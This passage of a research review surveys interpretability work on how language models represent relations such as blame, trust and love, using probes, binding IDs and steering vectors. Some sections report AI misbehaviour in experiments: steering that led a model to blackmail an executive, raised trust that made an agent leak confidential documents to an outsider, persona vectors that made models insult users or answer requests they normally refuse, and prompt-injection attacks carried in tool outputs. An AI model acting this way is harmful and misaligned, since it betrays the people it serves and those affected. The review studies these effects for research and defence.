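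In this study, the reader is always the one who trusts and the author is always the one whose trustworthiness is in question. The two groups of texts differ in how much trust there is, so a direction built from them would represent how credible an author seems, which is a one-place property. It would not represent trust between people in the story. For example, if a customer wrote a credible account of believing a dishonest salesman, the direction would represent the customer's credibility as an author but not their trust in the salesman.

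The same dataset has labels that could support a better test. The people who wrote the accounts also rated how far they themselves, other people or circumstances were responsible for what happened. Subtracting the average for accounts in which the writer holds someone else responsible from the average for accounts in which the writer takes responsibility would give a direction for whom the writer blames. The writer would always be the one blaming, but the target would vary. Yeo and colleagues instead trained a separate probe for each label, and the writer's own responsibility was among the labels they could read most easily in all three models.

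### Blame for one person at a time

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, October 2026) tests how language models assign responsibility and blame. In one of its stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that one has workers inside. A platoon leader knows about the workers but chooses that building anyway. A soldier, who also knows, carries out the order, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates how much the general, the platoon leader and the soldier are each to blame, in turn, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

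Other stories come from conflicts that people described on Reddit. Two psychology experts answered every question, and the researchers kept the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed. The best of 32 language models, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the experts 58 percent of the time. Its ranking of the people within each hand-built story, which is more relevant to roles, had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ranking. A model that judged everyone in a story alike couldn't achieve this.

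The researchers read the activation just before the answer in five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Theories of blame hold that blame depends on whether a person acted intentionally and voluntarily, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it and had a duty to do so. Linear probes for these five factors worked best for intention and duty, approaching 90 percent accuracy in the three larger models, where guessing gives 50 percent. For the hand-built stories, the researchers tested the probes on types of situation absent from training. Moving the activations along the intention or duty direction also shifted the models' judgments the way the theories predict, most reliably in the middle and later layers.

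Here the target varies while the story stays the same. The general and the platoon leader can have different labels in one text, and a probe that responds only to the text's topic then gets at least one of them wrong. To get both right, the probe needs an activation in which the model has already combined the story with the person in the question. The same is true of Gangloff's true and false statements about mathematical objects. The probe can indicate that the person in the question had a duty to prevent the harm, but it can't find that person in the story.

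The probes may not read a general understanding of each person's part. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so they may already have written that the general had a duty to check the building. The researchers compared the probes with a classifier based on the words of the story, but not with one based on the words of the reasoning. In the hand-built stories, a person's position also largely determines whether they have a duty, so a probe could do well by recognising commanders, supervisors and parents. Foreknowledge, which the researchers varied in every story template, was harder to read. But position can't be the whole explanation, because intention also varied in most templates and was among the easiest to read.

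"Blame" in this study also differs from blame in "The driver blames the mechanic", because the one who blames is the model or expert answering the questions, not a character in the story. The story determines who suffers the harm, but no question is about whether the soldier blames the general. A direction built from the answers would represent how much blame a person deserves, and two people could agree on that without either blaming the other.

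| Texts | Who has the attitude | Its object |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion stories | Always the character the story follows | Varies without a label |
| Emotion dialogues | Present or other speaker, with a label | Varies without a label |
| Trust accounts | Always the reader | Always the author |
| Blame questions | Always someone outside the story | Varies with the question |

### The missing role-swap test

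No published study appears to have scored role-swapped sentences on a mean direction for loving, blaming or trusting. The closest experiment is in *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, November 2026), which studies agents (those who act) and patients (those affected by the action) in general. It used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger), varying both who acts on whom and who comes first in the sentence. The sentences included actives, passives and several other constructions. The models were Qwen3.6-27B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

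When they trained and tested a linear probe on the same pair of people, it read the role from the last token of the sentence with 97.5 to 98.9 percent accuracy. This goes further than Zhang and McCoy's result for a fixed template, because the order of the names no longer reveals the role. The task may still be easier than the one Denning and colleagues set, in which the classifier had to handle constructions it had never seen.

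The probe did not carry over to new people. When it was trained on two of the pairs, its accuracy on the third fell to 28 percent at the last token, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to how they set up the probe. At the word for the person in question, accuracy on the new pair was above chance, at 59 to 64 percent. Both results are roughly what we would expect from the algebra of role labels.

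They also computed a role direction as a difference of means, for example by subtracting the average activation over sentences in which the doctor is acted on from the average over those in which the doctor acts. At the last token, this direction depended heavily on the choice of sentences. When they recomputed it on random resamples, its average cosine with the original was only 0.58 to 0.68, below the 0.8 they had required. A probe could read the role at that token almost perfectly, so the instability probably reflects small samples (24 sentences per role in the Qwen run) and a role difference that is small compared with everything else that varies.

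A similar test for loving would be cheap. Hollowell released the code and data for the Gemma vectors, so a researcher wouldn't need to write new stories. The test could go as follows:

1. Write sentences for many pairs of names, such as "Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana", in both the active and the passive.
2. Follow each with the same words and a second mention of one person, as in "Ana loves Ben. On Tuesday, Ana" and "Ben loves Ana. On Tuesday, Ana".
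3. Score the activation at the second mention on the loving vector.
4. Subtract each person's score as the beloved from the same person's score as the lover, and average over all the names and both voices. Call the result R.

| Result | What the vector tracks at a person's name |
|---|---|
| R close to zero | Love as a topic, or both roles equally |
| R clearly positive | The person who loves |
| R clearly negative | The person whom someone loves |

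The experiment with the two friends suggests that R should be positive. To judge whether R is large enough to matter, the researcher could divide it by the rise in the score when "met" becomes "loves". A ratio of 0.05 would mean that who loves whom affects the score little compared with whether the text mentions love at all. Unlike the sentences in Gangloff's tests, the two sentences of a swapped pair contain exactly the same words, so vocabulary can't explain a positive result.

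At the full stop, the differences between swapped sentences should cancel when averaged over all ordered pairs of names, so a different analysis is needed. The researcher could check whether "Ana loves Ben" consistently outscores "Ben loves Ana" when the verb changes to "adores" or the sentence becomes passive, and whether the gap disappears when the verb changes to "greets".

One drawback of using love is that people tend to return it. After reading that Ana loves Ben, a model might infer that Ben loves Ana too, which would reduce R even if the vector tracks the lover perfectly. Adding that Ben doesn't love her back would help, but it would introduce a negation. Blame is more convenient because a driver can blame a mechanic for a crash without the mechanic blaming the driver. However, neither "blaming" nor "trusting" is among the 171 words, so a researcher would have to build those vectors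 first. Half the stories should follow the person who blames and half the target of the blame, since otherwise the vector may acquire a default role.

For a monitor, the test should use chats. The user could write "You deleted the file" in one version and "Priya deleted the file" in another, with everything else the same, and the assistant could accuse the user or Priya in two more. Comparing the user's accusations with the assistant's would show whether the blame vector is sensitive to who is blaming, and comparing the two accusations by the same speaker would show whether it is sensitive to who is blamed.

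## Interventions on how a model ties participants to predicates

A model can answer "Who loves Ben?" correctly even if its vector for loving fails every role-swap test, so the roles must be somewhere in its activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we can know which concepts are active without knowing which statement they form. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

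Perhaps no single activation contains the whole statement. The activations at "Ana" and "Ben" might each carry a small mark, and the model might match them up by comparing the marks. Researchers test such ideas by editing activations while the model runs and checking whether its answers change as predicted. Most of these experiments use simple facts, such as where someone lives.

### Binding IDs

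Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts about two people. One text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model answers in four steps:

1. It gives each pair of a person and a country a tag, which they call a *binding ID*. The tag depends on whether the pair is the first or the second, not on who or what is in it.
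2. It adds the tag to the activation at the person's name.
3. It adds a matching tag to the activation at the country.
4. When a question names a person, it looks for the country with the matching tag.

If f is the part of an activation that identifies the word, the first pair has the activations

$$h_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad h_{\text{France}} = f(\text{France}) + b_A(0)$$

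and Bob and Thailand have b_E(1) and b_A(1) instead. The tags b_E(0) and b_A(0) needn't be the same vector, as long as the model can recognise that they belong together.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country tags, b_A(1) − b_A(0). They added it to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". This swaps the tags but leaves the countries in place. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same with the people's tags. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the answer the text supports.

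| Tags exchanged | First person (percent) | Second person (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| The countries' | 0 | 3 |
| The people's | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping either set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both restored the original answers, because the answer depends only on whether the tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags aren't just word positions, since the answers hardly changed when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the model's position signals for the two names. The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right a third of the time, tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for tags from the original task. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

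### What averaging does to a tag

Suppose Alice is in the first pair in half of a researcher's texts and in the second pair in the other half. The average activation at her name is then

$$f(\text{Alice}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(b_E(0) + b_E(1)\big)$$

If the order is balanced, all other names have the same average tag, so subtracting one group's average from another's removes it. If the order isn't balanced, part of a tag survives, but it only marks the first pair, so the same tag belongs to France in one text and to Thailand in the next.

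Averaging also loses whether the tags match. If Alice and France are each in the first pair half the time, each one's average tag is the same whether Alice lives in France in every text or in none. This is the same exclusive-or problem, spread over two tokens.

Feng and Steinhardt used averaging to find the tags that link each name to its country. They grouped 500 samples by whether the name-country pair came first or second, so the names and countries cancelled out and the tag remained. Even a perfectly isolated tag doesn't show where a person lives, because that requires comparing the tags on the name and the country in the same text.

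### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses this comparison to read whole statements, such as "Ana lives in Peru", from a model's activations. The method combines probes for content with a measure of whether two activations have matching tags.

The content probes cover names, countries, occupations and foods. Each word has its own difference-of-means direction, with the average over all words of the same kind subtracted. For example, the country probe returns the country with the highest score at each token, or nothing if every score is below a threshold.

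To measure binding, the researchers first need to know which directions the tags use. They move the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model can only guess which country goes with which person. Then they shift the activation at a name by a vector x and the activation at a country by a vector y, and apply the opposite shifts to the other pair. If x and y act as matching tags, the probability of the correct answer rises above one half. The second derivative of this probability with respect to x and y shows which directions work together, and the researchers keep the 50 strongest of 5,120. The binding similarity of two activations is a weighted dot product over these directions:

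$$d(h, h') = \sum_{i=1}^{50} s_i^2\,(u_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h')$$

Here u_i is one of the directions and s_i is its strength. The method assigns each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest similarity to it.

The researchers tested the method on Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people, which makes six statements. They trained the probes on simple template sentences and also tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. "Overlap" is the number of statements in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either.

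| Percent | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list correct, probes | 97 | 55 | 26 |
| Whole list correct, asking the model | 100 | 93 | 40 |
| Overlap, probes | 99 | 90 | 78 |
| Overlap, asking the model | 100 | 98 | 78 |

Replacing the 50 binding directions with random ones reduced the overlap on templates to 33 percent, so the content probes alone can't produce the higher overlap.

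Asking the model is simpler than using probes and usually more accurate, but a prompt or training can make it give false answers. When the text began with an instruction to answer the opposite, the overlap between the model's answers and the facts on templates fell to 49 percent, while the probes' overlap stayed at 99 percent. After the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts, its answers had no overlap with the facts, but the probes still reached 68 percent.

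The researcher must list every possible name, country, occupation and food in advance, and each list in the study had between 14 and 60 entries. Each list must also go with only one predicate, because the method infers "lives in" from the fact that Peru is a country and never reads it from the activations. It would therefore output "Ana lives in Peru" for a text in which Ana merely dislikes Peru, as long as the model binds Ana to Peru. The method is also less reliable with more people. In a text about three people, the similarity didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

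### Finding the partner by position, content or pointer

A tag that means "second pair" works well with two pairs, but a model may need other ways to find the right partner in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran a model on one list, then replaced the activation at the last token of the question with the one from another list. Their example uses these two lists:

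| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the copied activation | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The model's new answer about the original list shows what the copied activation contained. If it contained a position ("second pair"), the answer is jam. If it contained the content of the question ("Ann"), the answer is ale. If it contained a pointer to the word "pie", the answer is pie.

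All three signals (position, content and pointers) occurred. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups of items, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle. There the position signal was blurred and often led to a neighbouring group, while content and pointers were more precise. A formula combining all three reproduced the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely.

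The model needs pointers because the activation at "Ann" in "Ann loves pie" can't reflect the words that come later. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model therefore has to start from "pie", where a reference to Ann is available, and follow that reference back. It can't search for a name whose activation contains information about pie. Asking who loves pie and asking what Ann loves thus rely on different information from the same sentence. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the model keeps one copy of a reference beside the information and another at the token where the model will need that information.

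*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) also examines how models represent the relation. If Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the model must tie Berlin to both Jose and the relation "lives in". In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activation at each city encoded one number for the person and another for the relation, and the cities formed a grid when plotted by these numbers. Moving activations along one axis of the grid made the model favour the city in the neighbouring cell as its answer.

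The numbers follow the order in which people and relations first appear, although relations with similar meanings also get similar numbers. "Second relation" might mean living somewhere in one text and liking something in another, so averaging over texts with different orders would blur the relation too. Dai and colleagues don't settle how the numbering works when something changes from being described to describing something else, as Ben does if "Ben loves Cleo" is followed by "Ana loves Ben".

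In all these accounts, the model retrieves links as needed. Consistent with this, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that the final token in Llama 3.1 70B doesn't contain a full summary of which objects are in which boxes. A researcher who reads only the last token may miss links that are still available at earlier tokens.

### Detecting and repairing binding errors

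Retrieval can also fail when the right link is available. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight nouns, each paired with a task. After 64 random tokens, they asked which task was paired with one of the nouns. They trained a linear probe to predict the correct task from the activation at the end of the question.

On questions that the models got wrong, the probe was right about 32 percent of the time, averaged over the 14 models that made enough errors to measure. Picking one of the eight tasks at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn, the probe's answer changed with the question about half the time, so it wasn't just naming a prominent task from the list.

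A disagreement between the probe and the model is therefore a warning sign. A score based on this disagreement detected errors better than the model's own confidence, with an AUC 0.079 higher on average, but it wasn't clearly better than a simpler measure, how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

The researchers then used the probe to correct the model. For each task, they averaged the activations from training prompts in which it was the right answer. When the probe and the model disagreed on a new prompt, they subtracted the average for the model's answer from the average for the probe's answer and added a scaled version of the difference to the activation. On prompts with six pairs instead of eight, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tested, by 4 to 43 percentage points and by 17 on average. Random directions of the same length corrected far fewer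 errors. However, the correction also made the models get 3 to 36 percent of their originally right answers wrong.

Differences of means work here because the question has already singled out one noun. By the end of the question, the activation can contain the answer by itself. The direction then only has to represent "the answer is this task", and it doesn't represent whose task it is.

### Tensor products in a board game

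A model trained on Othello shows how directions for single facts can come from a structure of roles and fillers. The model learned only to predict legal moves, but its activations also contain the state of the board. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holds an opponent's piece. Earlier researchers read these states with a separate linear probe for each square, using 192 directions in total.

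Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treated squares as roles and their states as fillers. Their probe converts an activation into a grid of numbers B, then scores each combination of a square and a state:

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

This is the unbinding operation from tensor product algebra, and the probe learns the vectors r for the squares and f for the states from data. The probe was 99 percent accurate, the same as separate probes. Lee and colleagues also changed the state of individual squares in B and converted the change back into an activation. The model's predicted moves then matched the rules for the altered board almost perfectly.

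The new probe's smaller parameter count overstates how much structure the squares share. It has 57.5 percent as many parameters as the separate probes, but those have more than they need. With three states per square, only the differences between the scores matter, so 128 directions would be enough for separate probes, compared with 104 for the new one. The learned vectors for the squares are better evidence of shared structure, because their arrangement resembles the rows and columns of the board.

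Lee and colleagues could also compute the original directions from their probe, so a direction for "this square has an opponent's piece" is a combination of one role and one filler. A direction for "the assistant is the one blaming" might have the same form, but a direction for "loving" does not, because it leaves both people unspecified.

### When both parties are people

All these experiments pair things of different kinds, such as a person and a country, a noun and a task, or a square and a piece. Their kinds already determine their roles. In "Ann loves pie", the pie can't be the one who loves, so the model only has to link Ann with the pie.

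If a model only gives Ana and Ben matching tags, the tags can't distinguish "Ana loves Ben" from "Ben loves Ana". The binding similarity in propositional probes has the same limitation, because swapping h and h′ doesn't change the result. A model could solve the problem by giving the lover one type of tag, b_E, and the beloved the other, b_A. But the experiments on people and countries can't show whether models do this, because there b_E might just mean "person" and b_A "country".

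A few studies examine relations between things of the same kind. The probes in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) covered statements that relate two objects. Zhang and McCoy patched activations in sentences about two people but did not exchange their roles.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did exchange them. They tested 11 models with up to about 70 billion parameters on family trees, age comparisons and other relations. A typical text is "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The larger models answered questions about these texts well, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

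In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a text in which Eve is Daisy's daughter. If the models stored the relation as a property of the daughter, "has mother Daisy", they should have answered that Eve's mother was Daisy. Instead, they answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, so the models must represent that place separately from the name.

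The researchers then tested whether the activation at a name is a simple sum:

$$h(\text{name}, \text{role}) \approx f(\text{name}) + g(\text{role})$$

If so, subtracting a person's activation in one role from their activation in another cancels the name and leaves the difference between the roles. They computed this *role-swap vector* from one set of names, then added it to one person's activations in a new text and subtracted it from another's. In most of the relations and models, the answers changed as if the two people had exchanged roles. This is the favourable case in the algebra of role labels, where one direction works for any name.

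The vector may encode order of introduction rather than motherhood, because Alice is both the mother and the first person mentioned. Other activations would then record how the first person is related to the second. One could test this by computing the vector from "Alice has daughter Beth" and applying it to "Alice has mother Beth". A vector that encodes order should still exchange the two people, whereas one that encodes motherhood should push Alice further towards being the daughter, which she already is. The role probes of Dawlah and colleagues, which had to handle several constructions, carried over to new people much less well, though they also learned from only two pairs of people.

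Qin and colleagues also found that the models mostly stored the relations as they appeared in the text and combined them only when a question required it. A text that mentions only mothers and daughters might therefore produce little activation along a "grandmother" direction, even if the model can name the grandmother when asked.

Models don't store even one stated relation as a single fact. In attention, *keys* determine which earlier tokens a later token draws on, and *values* determine what it copies from them. By changing only a few values at Alice's name, the researchers made models answer that Beth's mother was Daisy, though the models still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth. A method that reads a relation in one direction could therefore contradict the model's answer in the other.

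These findings may not hold for every way of expressing a relation. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) found that models reason less well about families when the text uses invented words, such as "wug" for siblings, even though it defines them. Qin and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, but that doesn't test unfamiliar relation words.

Love also differs from motherhood in that it can be mutual. If Alice is Beth's mother, Beth can't be Alice's mother, so the model can infer one role from the other. To extend the role-swap experiment to love, a researcher could use texts in which only Ana loves Ben, only Ben loves Ana, or each loves the other. Swapping the roles should reverse the answers in the first two cases and leave them unchanged in the third.

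## Steering with a relational concept and whom it affects

Qin and colleagues exchanged two people's roles by adding a vector at one name and subtracting it at the other. Most steering is cruder, since researchers add the same vector at every token they steer. If h and h′ are the activations at the full stop of "Ana loves Ben" and "Ben loves Ana", then

$$(h + \alpha v) - (h' + \alpha v) = h - h'$$

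Adding the same vector to the activations of two sentences doesn't change the difference between them, including any information about roles in that difference. A loving vector can push both sentences towards love, but which person loves the other has to come from the context, which later layers combine with the added vector, or from the tokens where the researcher adds it.

Suppose a model is about to continue a story in which Ana and Ben have crashed a car, and a blame vector multiplies the odds of blame by six without affecting anything else:

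| Continuation | Before steering (percent) | After steering (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana blames Ben | 10 | 34 |
| Ben blames Ana | 5 | 17 |
| Neither blames the other | 85 | 49 |

Ana is twice as likely as Ben to do the blaming both with and without steering. A reader of only a few steered stories might therefore wrongly conclude that the vector makes Ana blame Ben.

### Choosing the object by choosing the tokens

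Sofroniew and colleagues directed an emotion at particular things by choosing which tokens to steer. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which activity it would prefer in every ordered pair from a list of 64, and converted the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

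They then added an emotion vector at the tokens of half the activities but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would pick a steered activity over an unsteered one that had the same rating before steering 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's score had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

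The "blissful" vector doesn't refer to any activity, so the steered tokens determine which activity becomes more attractive. The preference is the Assistant's because the question is addressed to the Assistant. The result for "hostile", however, doesn't show who is hostile. The activity could become less attractive because the Assistant is hostile to it or because it seems to involve hostile people. Asking separately whether the activity involves hostile people would help distinguish these explanations.

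Adding the "desperate" vector throughout a test scenario also made an early version of the model blackmail an executive more often, but the target came from the emails in the scenario, not the vector.

### Whose emotion the model reports

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whom a steered emotion attaches to. A vision-language model converts an image into tokens and processes them with the words of a question. The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors for six emotions, including anger and fear, from photographs of faces. They then added one vector at every image token while Qwen3-VL-8B processed a new photograph.

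The attribution test changed whom the question was about but kept the photograph and the added vector the same. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the added emotion, with the average change for the other five emotions in brackets. RAF-DB and AffectNet are collections of photographs.

| Question about | RAF-DB | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the photograph | +2.63 (−1.10) | +2.37 (−0.83) |
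| The assistant | +1.78 (−0.53) | +1.61 (−0.44) |
| A third party not in the photograph | +1.91 (−0.60) | +1.63 (−0.38) |

A rise of 2.63 multiplies the probability by about 14, and a rise of 1.78 multiplies it by about 6. The person in the photograph is affected most, but the rise for the other two is roughly 70 percent as large. Subtracting the vectors gives the same pattern in reverse.

This leak makes sense if the vector contains an emotion but not who feels it. The tokens of any later question can attend to the image tokens, even if the question is about the assistant. When the question is about an absent person, the model has little other information, so it may answer with the emotion in the image. When the question is about the person in the photograph, the model can also connect that person with the image, which could account for the remaining difference.

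The vectors were much more selective about the kind of question. In a separate test on RAF-DB, they changed the model's answer about emotion for 47 percent of photographs, but its answer about gender for only 2 percent. Adding anger or fear also made the model more likely to answer "dangerous" than "safe". This effect again does not distinguish the roles, because an angry person may be the source of a danger and a frightened person may be its victim.

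The size of the leak is uncertain. In the main experiment, which asked "How does this person feel?", the same kind of steering raised the added emotion by 5.34 on RAF-DB, about twice as much as in the attribution test. Details of the question or the scoring may therefore matter more than whom the question is about. Xing and colleagues also report only changes from the unsteered model. If a photograph of an angry person makes the model report just as much anger in the assistant, the leak comes from how the model handles images and has little to do with steering.

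### Trust in whatever the vector is added to

*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) studies trust as a relation with two explicit roles, in which the assistant trusts the user. It defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party's actions. In practice, the assistant trusts the user when it acts on a claim it can't check.

Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations for the study, each with a trusting and a distrusting reply. In one conversation, a user wants to overwrite a shared code repository and says they have already told the other volunteers to delete their copies. The trusting reply gives the plain command, while the distrusting reply gives a version that overwrites the repository only if nobody has added new work. Both replies help the user, so the contrast isn't between helping and refusing.

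The researchers trained the vectors directly instead of averaging activations. They kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted the vectors until adding them made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting them made the distrusting reply more likely. They call each resulting set of vectors, one per layer, a steering matrix. They didn't also compute a difference of means from the same conversations, so the study doesn't show whether averaging would have worked less well.

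They trained one matrix for the user's last message and another for the assistant's reply, in each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 200 new conversations, adding either matrix made the replies more trusting and subtracting it made them less so, as judged by another language model that compared steered with unsteered replies. Its judgments matched those of human raters in 78 percent of a sample of 60 comparisons.

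The two matrices have similar effects but are nearly orthogonal, with cosines between −0.06 and 0.17. Variation between training runs doesn't fully explain this. In Qwen3.5-9B, matrices trained on English, Chinese, Spanish and French versions of the conversations had cosines of 0.56 to 0.64 with one another, whereas the user and assistant matrices had a cosine of 0.135. Perhaps the user matrix marks the user's claims as reliable, while the assistant matrix makes the reply rely on them. The emotion vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker were also nearly orthogonal. But here both matrices concern the assistant's trust in the user, so their low cosine doesn't show that the model distinguishes this trust from the user's trust in the assistant.

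The most informative result about roles comes from AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent works on a harmless task and comes across a malicious instruction in a tool output, such as a web page or a list of bank transactions. Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust with the matrix for user messages, but varied where they applied it. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Where the researchers lowered trust | Successful attacks (percent) |
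|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3 |
| User messages and tool outputs | 1.1 |
| User messages only | 21.2 |

In all six models, attacks succeeded less often when the researchers also steered the tool outputs, but not when they steered only the user messages. A vector trained on trust in users thus made the models distrust a web page when it was added to that page, so the steered tokens determine which source the model distrusts. The researchers suggest that the rise in the last row may occur because a model that trusts the user less relies more on other sources. They propose setting trust separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web content.

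Raising trust mainly affected whether the models did what someone asked. In one version of a scenario where an outsider asks the agent for confidential documents, Llama 3.1 70B leaked them in none of 25 runs without steering and in all 25 with the strongest steering. Raising trust did not generally increase blackmail, which nobody asks the agent to do.

Lowering trust at the strongest setting cut OLMo-3-7B's score on harmless agent tasks from 30.3 to 7.2 percent, although milder steering had little effect on most models. The matrices were nearly perpendicular to directions for refusal and sycophancy in the three models where the researchers checked, and steering with those directions didn't reproduce the results. The matrices may still capture something close to trust rather than trust itself, such as a general tendency to doubt.

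The trusted party varies in these experiments, but the assistant is always the one who trusts. The study does not test whether steering can change how much the user trusts the assistant, or how much one third party trusts another. A researcher could test this by adding the user-message matrix to "Ana told Ben that she had checked the brakes" and then asking whether Ben trusts Ana, whether Ana trusts Ben, and whether the assistant believes the message. If the matrix only marks a source as reliable, mainly the last answer should change.

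### A direction for "I" and "you"

In a chat, the two parties stay the same, so a vector could contain their roles. *The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to build such a vector. For a trait such as evil, it computes a direction for the model's persona by prompting the model to show or suppress the trait and taking the difference between the average activations in the two cases. It then feeds the same replies back to the model as user messages and computes a second direction, for the user's persona. The "I and Thou" vector is the first direction minus the second.

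In tensor product notation, let t stand for the trait, and let the two roles be self and other. In the ideal case, the subtraction gives

$$v = t\otimes r_{\text{self}} - t\otimes r_{\text{other}} = t\otimes(r_{\text{self}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

Taking the difference of means cancels out evil as a topic and leaves the information about which party is evil. Adding the vector should push the model towards "I am evil toward you", and subtracting it should push the model towards "you are evil toward me".

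In the post's examples, adding the evil vector made a model belittle a user who felt hurt and insult a rude one. Vectors for some other traits led models to answer requests they normally refuse. These examples are weak evidence because the post gives no measured rates and has a moderation notice citing insufficient quality.

The vectors with the strongest effects came from the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. At the end of the prompt, the model in the first condition has only read an instruction to be evil, while in the second condition it has just read an evil message. The subtraction there compares an instruction with a message, so it doesn't control for content. The post treats content as controlled because the same text serves as the model's reply in the first condition and the user's message in the second. Vectors averaged over the whole reply, which do cover the evil text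 in the first condition, had only mild effects.

The length of the combined vector may also matter. The post reports that this vector has effects that neither of its parts has alone. But the two parts are often nearly perpendicular, and the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either one. Unless the experimenters rescaled the combined vector, it would steer the model more strongly than either part would at the same coefficient.

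Even a clean version of the contrast would show only who has the trait. With two parties, changing who is evil usually also changes whom the evil is directed at, so the contrast never varies the target by itself. A contrast for the relation would also need texts in which the assistant is hostile to someone other than the user, such as the user's neighbour. A model with an evil persona would reply differently to different messages anyway, so the vector's different effects with hurt and rude users do not establish the post's claim that it must be relational.

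### When a probe succeeds and the average fails

A difference-of-means vector can steer poorly even when the activations clearly contain the distinction. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found this in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. He passed recordings of ten speakers through the model and, for each of four emotions, subtracted the average activation for neutral speech from the average for speech expressing that emotion.

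At two of the three layers Kuli steered, a linear probe distinguished angry, happy and surprised recordings with 66 to 68 percent accuracy on speakers outside its training data, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Yet when Kuli added the mean differences while Moshi spoke 720 neutral sentences, only sadness was clearly recognizable in the speech. The table shows the average probabilities from an automatic emotion classifier.

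| Added direction | Probability of that emotion | Strongest other emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.18 | Happy, 0.33 |
| Happy | 0.48 | Surprised, 0.28 |
| Sad | 0.65 | Happy, 0.04 |
| Surprised | 0.14 | Happy, 0.46 |

The directions for anger, happiness and surprise mostly contain what those emotions have in common. When Kuli computed the directions separately for each half of the speakers, the angry direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the other half's angry direction and 0.60 with its surprised direction. Subtracting neutral speech keeps everything that makes a voice sound lively, whichever emotion it expresses. A probe trained to tell the emotions apart can leave out that shared part.

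Removing the shared part only partly solves the problem. When Kuli removed half of it, the probability of anger rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and overtook happiness, but when he removed all of it, the probability fell to 0.02. Surprise never recovered. The shared part apparently helps make the voice sound emotional at all, so the best direction for detecting an emotion may not be the best one for producing it. Moshi's limits also contribute, because even when it re-renders a real angry recording, it retains only 40 percent of the classifier's anger score.

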